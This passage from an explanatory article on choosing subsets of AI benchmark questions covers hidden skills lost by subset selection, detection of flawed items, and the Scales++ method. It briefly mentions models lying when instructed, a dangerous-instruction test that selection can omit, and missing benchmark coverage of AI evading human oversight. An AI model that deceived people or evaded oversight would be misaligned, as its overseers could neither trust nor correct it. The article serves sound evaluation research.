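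Gutierrez and colleagues then gave each question a new weight, learned from smaller models, to make the weighted total predict helpfulness. The correlation with helpfulness rose to 0.67 using all the questions and to 0.68 using only the 1,500 that metabench's method had kept. The subset therefore still contained information that helps predict helpfulness, but the ordinary total didn't capture it well. However, a maths question might get a large weight only because models that solve it also write in a style the reward model scores highly.

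#### Two skills that come apart

A subset can also lose something that the full benchmark measures. Suppose a benchmark has 80 algebra questions and 20 geometry questions, and every past model does equally well on both:

| | Algebra | Geometry | Full score | Prediction from algebra alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past model 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Past model 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Past model 3 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
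| New model | 90% | 20% | 76% | 90% |

Ten algebra questions predict the past models' scores as well as any ten questions could, apart from sampling error. If algebra questions also discriminate slightly better, a search for the most informative questions will choose only algebra. Testing the subset on held-out past models won't reveal a problem, because none of them is good at one skill and bad at the other. The lie-detection data was missing a combination in the same way, since no model in it gave a true answer after an instruction to lie.

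The prediction is 14 points too high for the new model. The full score of 76% is correct as a total, but it doesn't show the weakness either, because a model that scored 76% on both skills would get the same total. A simple precaution is to test each new model on some random questions from outside the subset. If it gets 90% of the subset right but only five of 20 geometry questions, the old correlation no longer holds.

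Selection can miss a rare skill for the same reason. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) studies how to choose a few whole benchmarks that predict a model's scores on the others. Scores are highly redundant. Among 5,452 models tested on the 57 MMLU subjects, two underlying dimensions account for 90% of the variance. One of Smola's methods first picks the benchmark with the largest sum of squared correlations with all the benchmarks, including itself.

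Suppose the candidates include three chemistry tests that correlate 0.95 with one another, and an unusual test that correlates with none of the other candidates. Each chemistry test has a sum of squared correlations of at least 1 + 2 × 0.95², or about 2.8, while the unusual test has a sum of 1. The method therefore picks a chemistry test and leaves the unusual test until late. An alternative based on entropy would pick the unusual test early, because the chosen tests predict it worst, but Smola found that this alternative generally predicts the remaining scores less well. Leaving out the unusual test is sensible if the aim is to estimate scores by running few tests. But if it is the only test that checks whether a model follows dangerous instructions, it is the one that most needs running, because the other tests don't predict its result.

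### Flawed questions

Some questions have a wrong answer key, faulty marking or ambiguous wording, or test something other than the intended ability. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) looks for such questions by comparing which models get which questions right. If most questions measure the same ability, models that get one right should tend to get the others right. A question with a wrong key doesn't fit this pattern, because strong models give the true answer and are marked wrong.

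For each pair of questions, the method measures how much of the variation in one question's results an increasing function of the other's can explain, and gives that amount the sign of the association. Each question's score is the average over all the pairs that include it, and people review the lowest-scoring questions first. On three AI benchmarks where reviewers had already identified flawed questions, the method separated flawed questions from sound ones with AUCs of 0.91, 0.87 and 0.86. A question's average ordinary correlation with the other questions did almost as well, at 0.89, 0.87 and 0.87, while the discrimination parameter from item response theory ranged from 0.71 to 0.87. The new measure is only a small improvement on the average correlation, but both are useful and easy to compute.

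Hardy and colleagues warn that the method may flag too many questions when a test deliberately mixes abilities. Once there are several models like the new one in the example, scores on the geometry questions will stop correlating with scores on the algebra questions, so the method could flag geometry questions that have nothing wrong with them. Deleting every flagged question would then remove the questions that test the rare skill along with the faulty ones.

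In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a related check whose results varied greatly with the models used. They asked six models each question 20 times and flagged a question if stronger models did worse on it than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. The check flagged 48% to 58% of the questions in GPQA, a science benchmark, and 4% to 8% of those in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it flagged 4% with one family of models and 28% with a mixed group. A flag means only that the models' order on one question conflicts with their overall order. Hu and colleagues use flags to choose questions for review, not as proof of a defect.

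These checks also miss flawed questions that stronger models still get right more often. Suppose a marking program rejects correct answers unless they follow an unusual format, and stronger models follow format instructions better. The question then separates strong models from weak ones very well, so it has high discrimination and correlates with the rest of the test. Selection by information will favour it, even though it partly measures formatting. If later models all learn the format, the question will no longer separate them as it did before.

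Finding such flaws requires looking at the tasks and how they are scored. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks. Running such an agent is an easy way to find this kind of error, and it doesn't depend on how past models compare.

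Caban also distinguishes content validity, which is whether a test covers the full range of what it is supposed to measure, from the criterion and construct validity that Cronbach and Meehl discussed. An algebra-only subset would lack content validity as a maths test even if it predicted every past score. The full benchmark may lack it too. Caban cites an analysis of about 195,000 benchmark questions that found none on several abilities relevant to losing control of AI, such as evading human oversight, so no subset of those questions could test those abilities.

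### Choosing questions by the abilities they demand

Bean and colleagues propose choosing questions by their content instead of by past results. Their method, Scales++, works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o rates how much each question demands each of 16 abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences, on a scale from 0 to 5.
2. An algorithm groups questions with similar ratings and picks one from the centre of each group.
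3. The new model answers the chosen questions, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group.
4. A second estimate uses the chosen answers to predict, from the ratings, how the model would do on every other question. The final score is a weighted average of the two estimates.

In the two-skill example, GPT-4o would probably rate algebra and geometry questions differently, even though every past model did equally well on both. The two kinds of questions would then likely fall into separate groups, and the subset would include some geometry questions.

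The method seems to cost little or nothing in predictive accuracy. Bean and colleagues tested it on the 95 most recently released of 395 models, which is a more realistic test than a random split. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Questions asked | Random | tinyBenchmarks method | Scales++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 71 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| About 143 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| About 287 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

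The differences between Scales++ and the best alternative were small, and with 143 questions random selection did slightly better. On individual benchmarks, Scales++ beat all the other methods or came within two points of them in about 70% of cases, but it did particularly poorly on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

The clearer advantage of Scales++ is that it needs less preparation. Rating a question takes 16 calls to GPT-4o, while the competing methods need about 300 models to answer it first. A faster version predicts the ratings with a small network that takes another language model's representation of the question as input, so it is a kind of probe. It rated all 28,659 questions in less than 20 minutes. A new benchmark may have no past results for the competing methods to use. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Scales++ used 1% of the questions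 to predict the scores of six recent models with an average error of 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random selection. With 2%, the errors were 2.9 and 3.2.

Choosing questions by their rated demands doesn't establish construct validity. The ratings are GPT-4o's judgements of what a question requires, and a model may solve a "reasoning" question by remembering the answer. A question with a wrong answer key will usually get the same ratings as a sound one. A rare skill can still be left out if there are fewer groups than kinds of question, and the method is still designed to predict the benchmark's total score. A researcher would need other evidence to claim that the geometry questions measure geometry, such as scores that agree more with a differently designed geometry test than with an algebra test.

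Requiring a subset to cover certain kinds of questions can also reduce its accuracy. When Spagliardi and colleagues drew their fixed subsets evenly from four levels of difficulty, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.84 on AIR-Bench and from 0.90 to 0.84 on SimpleSafety, at the subset sizes in the earlier table. It rose slightly on Anthropic Red Team and WMDP, and by 0.09 on SafetyBench.

Replacing two of ten algebra questions with geometry questions makes the score less precise for a typical past model. Suppose each algebra question has an information of 1 for such a model, and each geometry question has 0.25. Ten algebra questions give a standard error of 1/√10, or 0.32. Eight algebra questions and two geometry questions give 1/√8.5, or 0.34, which is about 8% larger. But the 14-point error on the new model disappears on average if each skill's result is weighted by its share of the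 benchmark. Two questions are too few to measure geometry reliably, so a researcher who cares about geometry itself would need to ask more.
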